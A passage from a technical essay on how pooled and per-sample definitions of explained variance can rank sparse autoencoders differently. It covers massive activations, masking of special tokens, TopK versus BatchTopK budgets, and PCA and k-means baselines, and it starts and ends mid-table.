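| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 | 2024–2025 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Not determinable from descriptions alone |
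| dictionary_learning, sparsify, OpenAI's SAE code | Various | ? | ? | ? | ? | Not determinable without the code |

The three code bases in the last row are closely related to work in the rows above, but we can't infer their formulas from that. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEBench's SAEs with dictionary_learning but may not have scored them with it. EleutherAI's sparsify follows Gao and colleagues in using TopK SAEs, but it could normalise errors differently. Code released with a paper, such as OpenAI's, may also average in a different order from the paper's definition.

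SAELens and *SynthSAEBench* use different formulas for "explained variance", as their rows in the table show, so their figures may not be comparable. The formulas differ even though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* as an extension of SAELens.

Suppose one paper scores dictionary A from the ten-token example with the *SynthSAEBench* formula, and another scores dictionary B with the formula quoted from SAELens. A appears to lead by 89.1% to 86.4%. If the papers swap formulas, B leads by 87.9% to 76.0%. Both papers would call their figure explained variance, and both would have calculated it correctly.

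Running the code on a small case with a known answer is a quick way to find out what it computes, and it works for any version. Take four activations with one coordinate each, 15, −5, 6 and 4, and the reconstructions 15, −5, 5 and 3. The mean activation is 5. The first two tokens are far from it and reconstructed perfectly, and the other two are close to it and off by 1. With all four in a single batch, each formula gives a different score:

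| Formula | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 99.0% |
| Per-sample | 50.0% |
| Pooled, uncentred | 99.3% |
| Per-sample, uncentred | 97.7% |
| Error variance | 99.5% |

Code that returns 99.0% might still average over batches. To check, one can run the same tokens as two batches, the first two and then the last two. A truly pooled score stays at 99.0%, but a batch-averaged one falls to 50.0%, because the second batch has an FVU of 1 and counts as much as the first. (With only one coordinate, the test can't detect averaging over coordinates.)

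## Tokens of unusual size

Pooled and per-sample FVU can disagree only if some tokens lie much farther from the mean than others. How much this distance varies depends on the language model, the layer and which tokens are included. Most published measurements give a vector's length rather than its distance from the mean, so they are only a rough guide to $w$. In the earlier example with a large mean activation, tokens with $w = 5$ and $w = 100$ had similar lengths, 27.1 and 28.8.

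### Growth with depth and spread within a layer

Activations tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case in which $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. It grows faster if the layers' outputs point the same way as the sum. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be close to linear early in training, and reports that standard models reached lengths up to 120 times those of a redesigned "norm-agnostic" version.

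Residual-stream variance depends heavily on the model's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several models with 1.3 billion parameters. A model with the paper's own method ended with 4 times the variance of a standard model and 14 times that of a model with Layer-Norm Scaling, which is meant to suppress the growth of variance.

Within a single layer, however, only the spread among tokens can separate the two scores.

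In theory this spread could be tiny, because the length of a vector with many independent, normally distributed coordinates is nearly constant. With 3,584 such coordinates of equal variance and zero mean, the standard deviation of the length would be only about 1.2% of its average. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports this kind of concentration in length in real models when comparing their states across prompts.

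*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much the length varies within different groups of tokens, three quarters of the way through seven models. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean, averaged over several text collections.

| Model | Last token of each prompt | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
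|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

The last column is closest to an SAE evaluation, which normally scores every position in a text. It is much higher than the others because it pools positions whose activations typically have very different lengths. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the rest. But in Gemma, the last prompt tokens already vary a lot, from 17% on medical questions to 88% on arXiv papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to where Gemma normalises its activations.

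The last-token figures also suggest realistic values for the earlier toy model, in which $w$ was lognormal and $s$ was the variance of $\log w$. If distances from the mean vary as much as lengths do, the Llama model's spread of 8% corresponds to $s \approx 0.026$ and Gemma's 52.7% to $s \approx 0.98$. If two dictionaries' error exponents differ by 0.2, the per-sample score could then reverse a pooled lead of about 0.5% in the Llama model and 22% in Gemma. The choice of average may therefore matter much more in some models than in others, even among ordinary tokens.

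According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), token lengths typically differ widely in vision transformers but are similar in protein language models.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extreme lengths come from a few coordinates on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a coordinate of an activation vector whose absolute value is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 coordinates of a short text at one layer met this definition.

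| Model | Largest absolute value | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token, first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

These values barely change with the input, and the model seems to use them as constants. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made the model stop working, while setting them to their averages hardly changed its performance. The tokens with these values are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

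*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is so prone to this. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. That map pushes the token's vector towards a direction that an early MLP block then greatly amplifies. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so nearly the same thing happens to them. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, so the first token's identity hardly matters.

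After an early layer adds these values, they stay in the running total until a late layer cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two. The inputs to an SAE trained on almost any layer in between will therefore include them.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, measured the lengths of whole vectors. At layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, the average length of first-token vectors rose from 3.49 to 932.25 within one MLP block, while ordinary tokens at that layer averaged 46.88. The very long vectors were also nearly parallel, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs. A dictionary should therefore be able to reconstruct them easily, but these measurements don't show how well SAEs do so in practice.

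If we approximate $w$ by squared length, a first token in LLaMA2-7B counts about 395 times as much as an ordinary token in the pooled score. In a 128-token sequence, it would carry 76% of the weight.

The size of these values also depends on how the language model was trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters, and the largest activation in their standard version was 3,818. Without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), it was 12,275. With an extra normalisation step at the end of each block, it was 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. Since $w$ grows with the square of these values, the extra step would cut the largest coordinate's contribution to $w$ by a factor of 54. First tokens could therefore have very different weights in pooled FVU for two language models of similar quality.

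### One token against a thousand

Suppose 1,000 tokens each have $w = 100$ and a relative error of 0.2, so pooled and per-sample FVU are both 0.2. Adding one token with $w = 100{,}000$ and a perfect reconstruction leaves the total squared error at 20,000 but doubles the total variance to 200,000, which halves pooled FVU to 0.10. Per-sample FVU falls only to $200/1001 \approx 0.1998$.

A batch-averaged score falls between the two. If we draw random batches of 100 tokens from a large population with this mix, about 90% of batches contain no large token and have an FVU of 0.20. Nearly all the others contain exactly one and have an FVU of 0.018. The average over batches is about 0.183.

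Suppose a second dictionary has a slightly lower relative error on the ordinary tokens, 0.19, but leaves 2% of the large token's variance unexplained. Its pooled FVU is $(19{,}000 + 2{,}000)/200{,}000 = 0.105$ and its per-sample FVU is 0.190. It ranks above the first dictionary on the per-sample score but below it on the pooled score, where the 2% error on the large token outweighs the 5% reduction in error on a thousand ordinary ones.

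The effective number of tokens measures how concentrated the pooled weights are:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2} = \frac{N}{1 + \left(\text{sd}(w)/\bar{w}\right)^2}.$$

It equals $N$ when all tokens have the same variance, and approaches 1 when one token has nearly all the variance. In the example, which has 1,001 tokens, it is $200{,}000^2 / (1{,}000 \times 100^2 + 100{,}000^2)$, or about 4. If relative errors were independent and equally noisy, the pooled score would be as noisy as a plain average over four tokens.

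Two million tokens with the same mix would have an effective number of about 8,000, which is plenty for a stable estimate, but half the weight would still come from one in every 1,001 tokens.

For the LLaMA2-7B sequence, with one first token that counts as much as 395 others, the effective number is 1.7 out of 128. Aparin and Gaintseva's figures give a rougher indication for newer models. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, and squared length again stands in for $w$, Hölder's inequality gives

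$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} \le \frac{1}{1 + c^2}.$$

The effective number of tokens is at most about 4% of the total for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 34% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 50% for Gemma-2-9B-it, and it may be far lower. In the LLaMA2-7B sequence, for example, $c$ is 1.45 and the limit is 32%, but the effective number is only 1.4% of the tokens.

### Can the denominators get too close to zero?

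The per-sample score's weakness is instead its sensitivity to errors on tokens close to the mean. In the ten-token example, the two small tokens accounted for two thirds of dictionary A's per-sample FVU. One commenter on Heimersheim's post objected that if some denominators were almost zero, a few tokens could dominate the average.

The objection is right for the textbook $R^2$, where each observation is a single number. If the values have a smooth distribution that includes the mean, the average of $1/w$ is infinite. But activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, and in high dimensions very little of the volume is near the mean.

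Suppose the probability density of the activations near $\mu$ is at most $C$. The tokens within a distance $R$ of the mean then contribute at most

$$C S_d \int_0^R \frac{1}{\rho^2}\, \rho^{d-1}\, d\rho = \frac{C S_d R^{d-2}}{d-2}$$

to the average of $1/w$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the mean and $S_d$ is the surface area of a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. This is finite whenever $d$ is greater than 2. Tokens farther away contribute at most $1/R^2$. So the average of $1/w$ is finite, and per-sample FVU is finite too as long as the squared error stays bounded near the mean. With one or two dimensions, the integral diverges.

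For a normal distribution with the same variance in all $d$ directions, the average of $1/w$ is exactly $d/(d-2)$ times $1/\bar{w}$. That is 0.06% above $1/\bar{w}$ for 3,584 dimensions and 25% above it for ten. For three dimensions it is three times as large. (The noise in the score also depends on the average of $1/w^2$, which is finite here only if $d$ is greater than 4.)

The relevant $d$ is the number of directions with a meaningful share of the variance, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs are confined to a lower-dimensional subspace across several model families. This lowers $d$, but the average would become infinite only if $d$ were very small.

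The worry is more serious at a site whose output is nearly constant for most tokens, because the distribution there isn't smooth. For example, if an MLP outputs the same vector for 99% of tokens and a vector 100 units away for the other 1%, the mean is 1 unit from the common vector, so $w$ is 1 for the common tokens and 9,801 for the rare ones. A dictionary with a squared error of 5 on every token then has a pooled FVU of about 0.05 and a per-sample FVU of about 4.95, which correspond to variance-explained scores of about 95% and −395%.

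Padding could produce a similar pattern. If an evaluation pads short texts and scores the padding tokens, their many similar vectors may pull the mean towards them and end up with very small denominators.

Most studies record lengths, so there is much less evidence about which ordinary tokens lie near the mean than about which ones are huge. Rare characters from scripts with little training data may be one group that does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these characters' embeddings had hardly moved from their initial values, which could leave them bunched together in the earliest layers, though not necessarily near the mean. Anyone with the activations can check by sorting tokens by $w$ and measuring how much of the per-sample score comes from the lowest 1%.

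### Masking special tokens

Karvonen and colleagues mask start, end and padding tokens in SAEBench so that SAEs not trained on them are evaluated fairly. The masking also helps both scores, because excluding a start token can remove the largest weights from pooled FVU, and excluding padding can remove some of the smallest denominators from per-sample FVU.

In the example with 1,001 tokens, masking the large token raises the first dictionary's pooled FVU from 0.10 to 0.20, the same as its per-sample FVU. The second dictionary then does better on both scores, with 0.19.

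Masking only special tokens can miss massive activations, however, because they depend largely on position. Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start token, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found massive activations on whichever ordinary token came first, hundreds or even thousands of times as large as the activations on other tokens.

Masking only the first token can miss delimiters. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also has unusually large activations. If it and the first token each count 395 times as much as an ordinary token, together they make up 86% of the pooled weight in a 128-token sequence. After the first token is masked, the delimiter still makes up 76%.

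A start marker can change whether a delimiter has massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B these activations sit on the first full stop, but move to the start marker if the text begins with one. Masking removes them from the score only if the text has a start marker. The SAELens fix to the option that adds start markers could therefore have changed pooled scores considerably, even with the same SAE, text and formula.

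Sequence length also matters because it determines what share of tokens come first in their sequence. SAEBench trains its SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens but computes its basic metrics on sequences of 128. If an evaluation included first tokens, they would be eight times as common at the shorter length.

Extreme tokens can make a dictionary look better on the per-sample score even when a mask removes them from the average. This happens if the code calculates $\mu$ from all tokens before applying the mask, because the masked tokens then still affect every denominator. Suppose one token in 128 is 100 times as far from the centre of the ordinary tokens as a typical ordinary token is. It shifts the mean by 0.78 of that typical distance, which raises the average $w$ of the ordinary tokens by 61%. A relative error of 0.20 would then become about 0.12. If the token were only 20 times as far away,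 $w$ would rise by about 2.4%.

Masking by position or by size, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* does, closes most of these gaps, but someone has to choose the size cutoff. Masking also doesn't change the spread in length among ordinary tokens, which is uncertain for SAEBench's main model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the last tokens of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models, including Gemma-2-2B. In the later layers, the standard deviation of the length was at most 14.6% of the mean, far below the 52.7% for Gemma-2-9B-it, but the spread was larger in some layers of Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are at layer 12, about halfway through the model.

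## How reconstruction error grows with activation size

Even when activation sizes vary widely across tokens, the two scores differ only if relative error changes with size. They can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders only if that change differs between the dictionaries.

Statisticians call data heteroscedastic when the scatter around a trend changes along the trend, as it did for Royall's hospitals. SAE errors may well be heteroscedastic too. For example, squared errors might range from 1 to 3 for tokens with $w = 5$ and from 5 to 25 for tokens with $w = 100$, in which case both the typical error and its scatter grow with size. The error exponent $g$ describes only the typical error, which matters more here because the scatter mostly averages out over millions of tokens.

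### Predicting a token's error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied errors token by token. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only the tokens after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they then fitted a linear prediction of squared error from the activation vector,

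$$e_t \approx a \cdot x_t + a_0,$$

on 150,000 of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared error for most SAEs, but much less in the first and last few layers.

Their explanation starts from the idea that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. If each feature has a typical strength, its presence adds a roughly fixed amount to the activation's squared length, and a linear function can add up those amounts. The same reasoning applies to the squared length of the error, because the error consists largely of features the SAE has not learned. A linear function predicted the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly.

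Token variance must then be close to linear in $x$ too, since $w = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\mu \cdot x + \lVert \mu \rVert^2$. Relative error is therefore roughly the ratio of two linear functions of the same vector. But we can't tell from a high $R^2$ whether $e$ grows faster or slower than $w$, or whether it grows with $w$ at all, because the direction $a$ could mainly pick out features that are common on tokens with small activations.

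In an appendix, Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error of wide SAEs on Gemma 2 9B from the activation's length alone. This worked much less well than using the whole vector, so two tokens with activations of the same length can have very different errors.

A weak link between size and error tends to make relative error higher on small tokens. To see why, fit a straight line $e = \alpha + \beta w$, with $\rho$ the correlation between $e$ and $w$. The slope is $\rho\,\text{sd}(e)/\text{sd}(w)$, and the constant $\alpha$ is positive exactly when

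$$\rho \cdot \frac{\text{sd}(e)}{\bar{e}} < \frac{\text{sd}(w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Suppose pooled FVU is 0.20, both $e$ and $w$ have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, and $\rho = 0.5$. With $\bar{w} = 100$, the line is $e = 10 + 0.1w$, so relative error falls from 0.30 at $w = 50$ to 0.17 at $w = 150$. At this correlation, relative error would rise with $w$ only if squared errors varied more than twice as much as token variances, relative to their means. This is an inference, because Engels and colleagues used length instead of $w$ and were not studying relative error.

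Their results leave other gaps. Starting at position 200 removes most of the tokens with massive activations. The probe's $R^2$ is also a pooled score, so it depends mostly on tokens with unusually large or small errors. The study covers both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but the two types were trained on different language models, so any difference between them could be due to the SAE design or the model.

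In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance, but error along it made up less than 0.3% of the TopK SAEs' total error. Tokens with massive activations, which are very far from the mean, mostly differ from it along this direction, so their relative error is probably tiny. That would put the exponent below 1 across the full range of sizes, even for TopK.

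Comparisons between SAEs of the same design are probably safer. Engels and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 16,000 to a million elements and an L0 of about 60. They found that multiplying a smaller SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, token by token, though less well when the two were far apart in width. If the match were perfect, relative errors would differ by a constant factor and the averaging choice couldn't reverse the ranking. Zaher and colleagues also found that their per-token error and cosine distance, which ignores length, ranked SAE checkpoints similarly within a layer. But both measures give every token the same weight, so their agreement doesn't test whether pooled weights would change the ranking.

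### Training loss and input scaling

Plain squared error gives large tokens more influence during training. The gradient for a dictionary direction $d_i$ on one token is

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

If one token is ten times as far from the mean as another and has the same relative error, its coefficient $f_i$ and its error vector are both about ten times as large. Its contribution to the direction's gradient is therefore about 100 times as large. The two token variances also differ by a factor of 100.

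For ordinary tokens, the imbalance seems to be much smaller. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) sorted tokens into quarters by their distance from the decoder bias, which should be close to their distance from the mean. The median gradient was 1.6 to 2.0 times as large in the farthest quarter as in the nearest. They also reweighted the loss to even out the gradients, mainly to see whether single elements would match labelled concepts better. On that measure, reweighting closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the gap to a redesigned encoder. This result doesn't show how much reweighting would change the error exponent.

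Removing the largest direction from the training target gives a rough estimate of how much reconstructing it increases the error in the others. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that did not have to reconstruct the first principal component had 33.9% less error in all other directions, with the same number of active elements. In the other models tested, the reduction was only 0.8% to 4.9%.

Scaling the inputs can change these weights only if the scaling factor differs between tokens. For each SAE in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues scaled all the training inputs by a single constant. Lieberum and colleagues did the same for Gemma Scope, so tokens with large activations kept their extra weight in both.

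By scaling each vector to length one, Gao and colleagues made their training loss target the uncentred per-sample score instead of the pooled one.

Per-token scaling gives every vector the same length, but their token variances can still differ. If the mean of the scaled vectors has length 0.9, a vector pointing in the same direction as the mean has $w = 0.01$, and one at right angles to it has $w = 1.81$. The centred versions of the two scores can therefore still disagree.

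### Fixed budgets and fixed thresholds

The rule that decides which elements fire should also affect the exponent. In Gao and colleagues' TopK design, the encoder subtracts a bias vector from the activation and adds no second bias afterwards. Doubling the difference between a token's activation and this bias doubles all its raw scores, so the same $k$ elements score highest and the error vector also doubles. If the bias equals the mean, $e$ and $w$ both rise by a factor of four and relative error stays the same. TopK SAEs with an additional encoder bias follow this only approximately.

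If the SAE uses a threshold, its error is no longer proportional to activation size. When an activation shrinks towards the decoder bias, its raw scores shrink but the threshold doesn't, so fewer elements fire. Eventually none do, and the SAE outputs only its bias, which gives a relative error of about 1.

In a BatchTopK SAE, the effective threshold during training is the lowest score in the batch's top $Bk$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* averages this threshold over many batches to get a fixed one for use after training. Barez and colleagues explain that a token's code then no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

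An example with two tokens illustrates the consequences. In this example, the dataset mean is zero and the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, so leaving out an element adds the square of its coefficient to $e$. The large token has coefficients of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The small token's coefficients are a quarter of the size, at 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their variances are 85 and 5.31.

| | TopK, $k = 2$ | Threshold of 1.5 | ReLU with L1 penalty |
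|---|---|---|---|
| Active elements, large token | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Active elements, small token | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $e$, large token | 5.00 | 1.00 | 7.75 |
| $e$, small token | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.56 |
| $r$, large token | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| $r$, small token | 0.059 | 0.247 | 0.671 |
| Pooled FVU | 0.059 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| Per-sample FVU | 0.059 | 0.129 | 0.381 |

All three have an L0 of 2. The threshold column applies to JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. It also applies to BatchTopK, which keeps the four largest coefficients in this batch (8, 4, 2 and 2). The pooled FVU in the threshold column is less than half of TopK's, but the per-sample FVU is more than twice TopK's.

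The ReLU column uses $\lambda = 3$, so the L1 penalty sets coefficients below 1.5 to zero and lowers the rest by 1.5. This shrinkage removes about 19% of a coefficient of 8 but 75% of a coefficient of 2, which makes the relative error on small tokens even higher.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each token and BatchTopK with a single multiplier for the whole batch. The multiplier acts as a penalty on each active element. In the example, the last element that TopK keeps removes 16 units of squared error on the large token but only 1 on the small one. With a shared multiplier, the last element kept removes 4 units on each token.

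Allocating the budget wherever it removes the most squared error maximizes the pooled score. For the per-sample score, the best strategy is to divide each coefficient by its token's distance from the mean before comparing coefficients. The two tokens here have the same pattern, so this strategy gives each of them two elements, as TopK does.

On the same activations and at the same L0, switching from pooled to per-sample scoring should therefore favour TopK over BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, and over SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs, which use the BatchTopK rule. ReLU SAEs should lose the most because of shrinkage. This is a prediction about the direction of the shift, so TopK's relative score might improve without its rank changing.

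### How large the shift could be

Suppose a token's relative error falls as $k^{-b}$ when it has $k$ active elements, with the same $b$ for every token. One more element then removes squared error in proportion to $w\,k^{-b-1}$. A common price makes this quantity equal across tokens, so

$$k \propto w^{1/(1+b)}, \qquad e \propto w\,k^{-b} \propto w^{1/(1+b)}.$$

The error exponent is therefore $1/(1+b)$ for BatchTopK, compared with 1 for TopK. In the lognormal model, where $s$ is the variance of $\log w$, working out the averages gives

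$$\frac{\text{pooled FVU, BatchTopK}}{\text{pooled FVU, TopK}} = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-g)s\right), \qquad \frac{\text{per-sample FVU, BatchTopK}}{\text{per-sample FVU, TopK}} = \exp\!\left(+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-g)s\right).$$

BatchTopK's advantage on the pooled score is exactly as large as its disadvantage on the per-sample score.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders depends on width and $k$. Near a width of 65,536 elements and $k = 32$, the formula gives $b$ as about 0.15, so doubling $k$ lowers the error by about 10%. The exponent for BatchTopK would then be about 0.87. With the spread of sizes estimated earlier from last-token lengths, BatchTopK's pooled lead and per-sample deficit would each be about 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7% for Gemma-2-9B-it. These figures are rough, partly because the formula describes how error varies across separate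 autoencoders, each trained at its own $k$, rather than across tokens in the same one.

Tokens also differ in complexity, which the model does not include. If two tokens have equal variance and relative errors of $4/k$ and $16/k$, giving each 40 elements produces relative errors of 0.10 and 0.40, which average 0.25. The best split of the same 80 elements, about 27 and 53, produces 0.15 and 0.30, which average 0.225. Here a flexible budget improves both scores equally. BatchTopK could therefore beat TopK on the per-sample score if complexity varies a lot and size varies little.

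### Evidence for and against the prediction

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* includes a histogram of active elements per token, which ranges from 1 to more than 80. The peak at the low end comes from start-of-sequence markers. This contradicts the simplest version of the prediction, because these markers often have the largest activations. They are nearly identical to each other, so one element may be enough to reconstruct them. SAEBench masks them, which removes this exception from its scores. The histogram doesn't separate the remaining tokens by activation size.

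Naihin and Stambler provide the most relevant data on activation size. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 elements on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with $k = 80$, and compared it with SAEs whose encoders depend much less on an activation's length. About 56,000 of the standard SAE's elements had no counterpart in the other dictionary. 86% of these elements' firings were on the farthest quarter of tokens, compared with the 25% expected if size made no difference. This supports the first half of the argument, that a shared budget goes disproportionately to tokens with large activations.

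Their reconstruction figures suggest instead that relative error is highest on large tokens. The standard SAE explained 77% of the variance overall, but its score within the farthest quarter was −184 (or −18,400%), and its reconstructions there were 9.5 times as long as the activations. An independently trained SAE had a similar score of −136. If relative error does follow this pattern, switching to the per-sample score would help BatchTopK.

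But these numbers are hard to reconcile. A reconstruction 9.5 times too long has a squared error at least 72 times the activation's squared length. If that were typical of a quarter of all tokens, pooled FVU would almost certainly be far above 1, not 0.23. Naihin and Stambler explain the −184 by pointing out that they divided by the variance within the quarter, which is small. For the pooled formula to give 77% on the same tokens, though, that variance would have to be under 0.5% of the overall variance. The overall and per-quarter scores may come from different tokens or different averages. (The paper describes its score as "computed per token and aggregated", which leaves the order of averaging open.)

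Relative error could still plausibly be higher on very large tokens. The two-token example assumed perpendicular directions, but a real dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, so they overlap. On a very large token, many partly relevant elements can exceed the threshold, and their combined contributions may far overshoot the activation. On the tokens where elements found only in the redesigned SAE fired, the standard SAE had 328 active elements and the redesigned one had 122. Relative error could therefore fall with size over most of the range, then rise for the largest tokens.

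Gao and colleagues replaced the TopK rule in trained autoencoders with a fixed threshold, using activations scaled to length one. For autoencoders trained to work at several values of $k$, the two rules gave nearly the same error at the same L0. This fits the idea that a threshold's advantage in pooled scores comes partly from differences in activation length, which the scaling had removed. But these autoencoders had learned their dictionaries under the TopK rule, so the test may understate what a threshold can do. They call a fixed $k$ for every token "likely suboptimal".

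Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, also scaled each activation to length one, but trained the SAEs with flexible budgets from the start. In this design, a token can't get more elements just because its activation is longer, so the prediction should be much weaker.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found almost no difference in pooled score between TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with $k = 32$. TopK explained 68.07% of the variance and BatchTopK 68.03%. The rough estimate above gave BatchTopK a 0.2% lower FVU for this model, or about 0.06 percentage points, which is too small for one pair of figures to confirm or rule out. The study's JumpReLU SAE scored 76.34%, but it had about 100 active elements per token, so its score isn't comparable.

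One could test this directly by plotting $\log e$ against $\log w$ for a TopK and a BatchTopK SAE on the same activations and comparing the slopes. Plotting the number of active elements against $w$ would also help separate the effect of the budget from that of the dictionary.

### What PCA and k-means optimise

Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering are common baselines for SAEs, and both minimise total squared error. PCA finds the directions through the mean that minimise this error, so no other linear projection with the same number of components has a lower pooled FVU.

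Minimising per-sample FVU instead requires dividing each token's deviation from the mean by that deviation's length, then running PCA on the results without subtracting a mean again. The resulting directions can be completely different from those of ordinary PCA. Suppose 10% of tokens lie at a distance of 10 from the mean along one axis and 90% lie at a distance of 1 along another, with each group split equally between the two sides of the mean.

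| Direction kept | Pooled FVU | Per-sample FVU |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (ordinary PCA) | 0.083 | 0.900 |
| Second axis (PCA on scaled deviations) | 0.917 | 0.100 |

Unlike SAEs, ordinary PCA guarantees a limit on how bad the per-sample score can get. A projection can't leave an error longer than the deviation it starts from, so relative error never exceeds 1 on any token when $\mu$ is the mean used in the fit.

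SAEBench's PCA baseline keeps every component, so it reconstructs perfectly on either score, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes a closer comparison by limiting both methods to 64 active coefficients. The SAEs beat both ordinary 64-component PCA and a version that chooses 64 components for each token, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Those figures are pooled, so the margin could differ if the scores were computed per sample.

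K-means places each cluster's centre at the plain average of its members, which minimises their total squared error. The per-sample score divides each token's squared error by its own $w$, so the centre should instead be an average weighted by $1/w$. The assignment rule stays the same, because dividing all of a token's squared distances by the same $w$ doesn't change which centre is nearest.

For example, a cluster might contain two tokens on the same side of the dataset mean, at distances of 10 and 2 along one line. Placing the centre at their average, 6, gives both tokens a squared error of 16, but relative errors of 0.16 and 4. Moving the centre to 2.3 lowers the cluster's per-sample FVU from 2.08 to 0.31 and raises its pooled FVU from 0.31 to 0.57. Heimersheim scored his clusters with the pooled formula, which k-means optimises. The same clusters could have had a much lower variance-explained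 score under the per-sample formula.

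## Whether published rankings depend on the definition

In Heimersheim's k-means experiment, mixing the two definitions changed a conclusion. It is less clear whether a ranking changes when all the scores switch from one definition to the other. The direct evidence on this comes from one small language model and, less certainly, from a few SAEs in an audit of SAEBench.

### Clusters against SAEs

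Heimersheim asked whether a high explained variance is evidence that activations are sums of a few sparse features. SAEs can compress the 512 coordinates of a Pythia-70M activation into about 100 active elements and still explain most of the variance, which he at first found fairly convincing. But the activations might just fall into clusters, and an SAE could score well by learning where the clusters are. In that case, an ordinary clustering method should score about as well.

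He ran k-means on layers 3 and 4 with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, to match the dictionary sizes of the SAEBench SAEs for that model. K-means amounts to an SAE with an L0 of 1. He also tried a hybrid that first fits some principal components and then clusters the residual. With 100 components, the hybrid has an L0 of 101.

In the comparison that Heimersheim later withdrew, the clusters explained up to 90% of the variance. Only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched that, and the hybrid beat the SAEs at most values of L0. The comparison used pooled scores for the clusters but per-sample scores for the SAEs. Heimersheim had copied the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEBench's results.

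When every method was scored with the pooled formula, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as vanilla SAEs (presumably the ReLU design) and less than the better SAEs, which often explained more than 90%. The hybrid now did about as well as vanilla SAEs. Heimersheim concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

### What the logs corrected

Heimersheim also posted logs with an "original" and a "corrected" score for each clustering. The difference between the two reflects both the averaging and his having forgotten to subtract the mean in the original. The last column below divides the original unexplained share by the corrected one.

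| Method | Layer | L0 | Original | Corrected | Ratio of unexplained shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 4,096 clusters | 3 | 1 | 88.87% | 85.68% | 0.777 |
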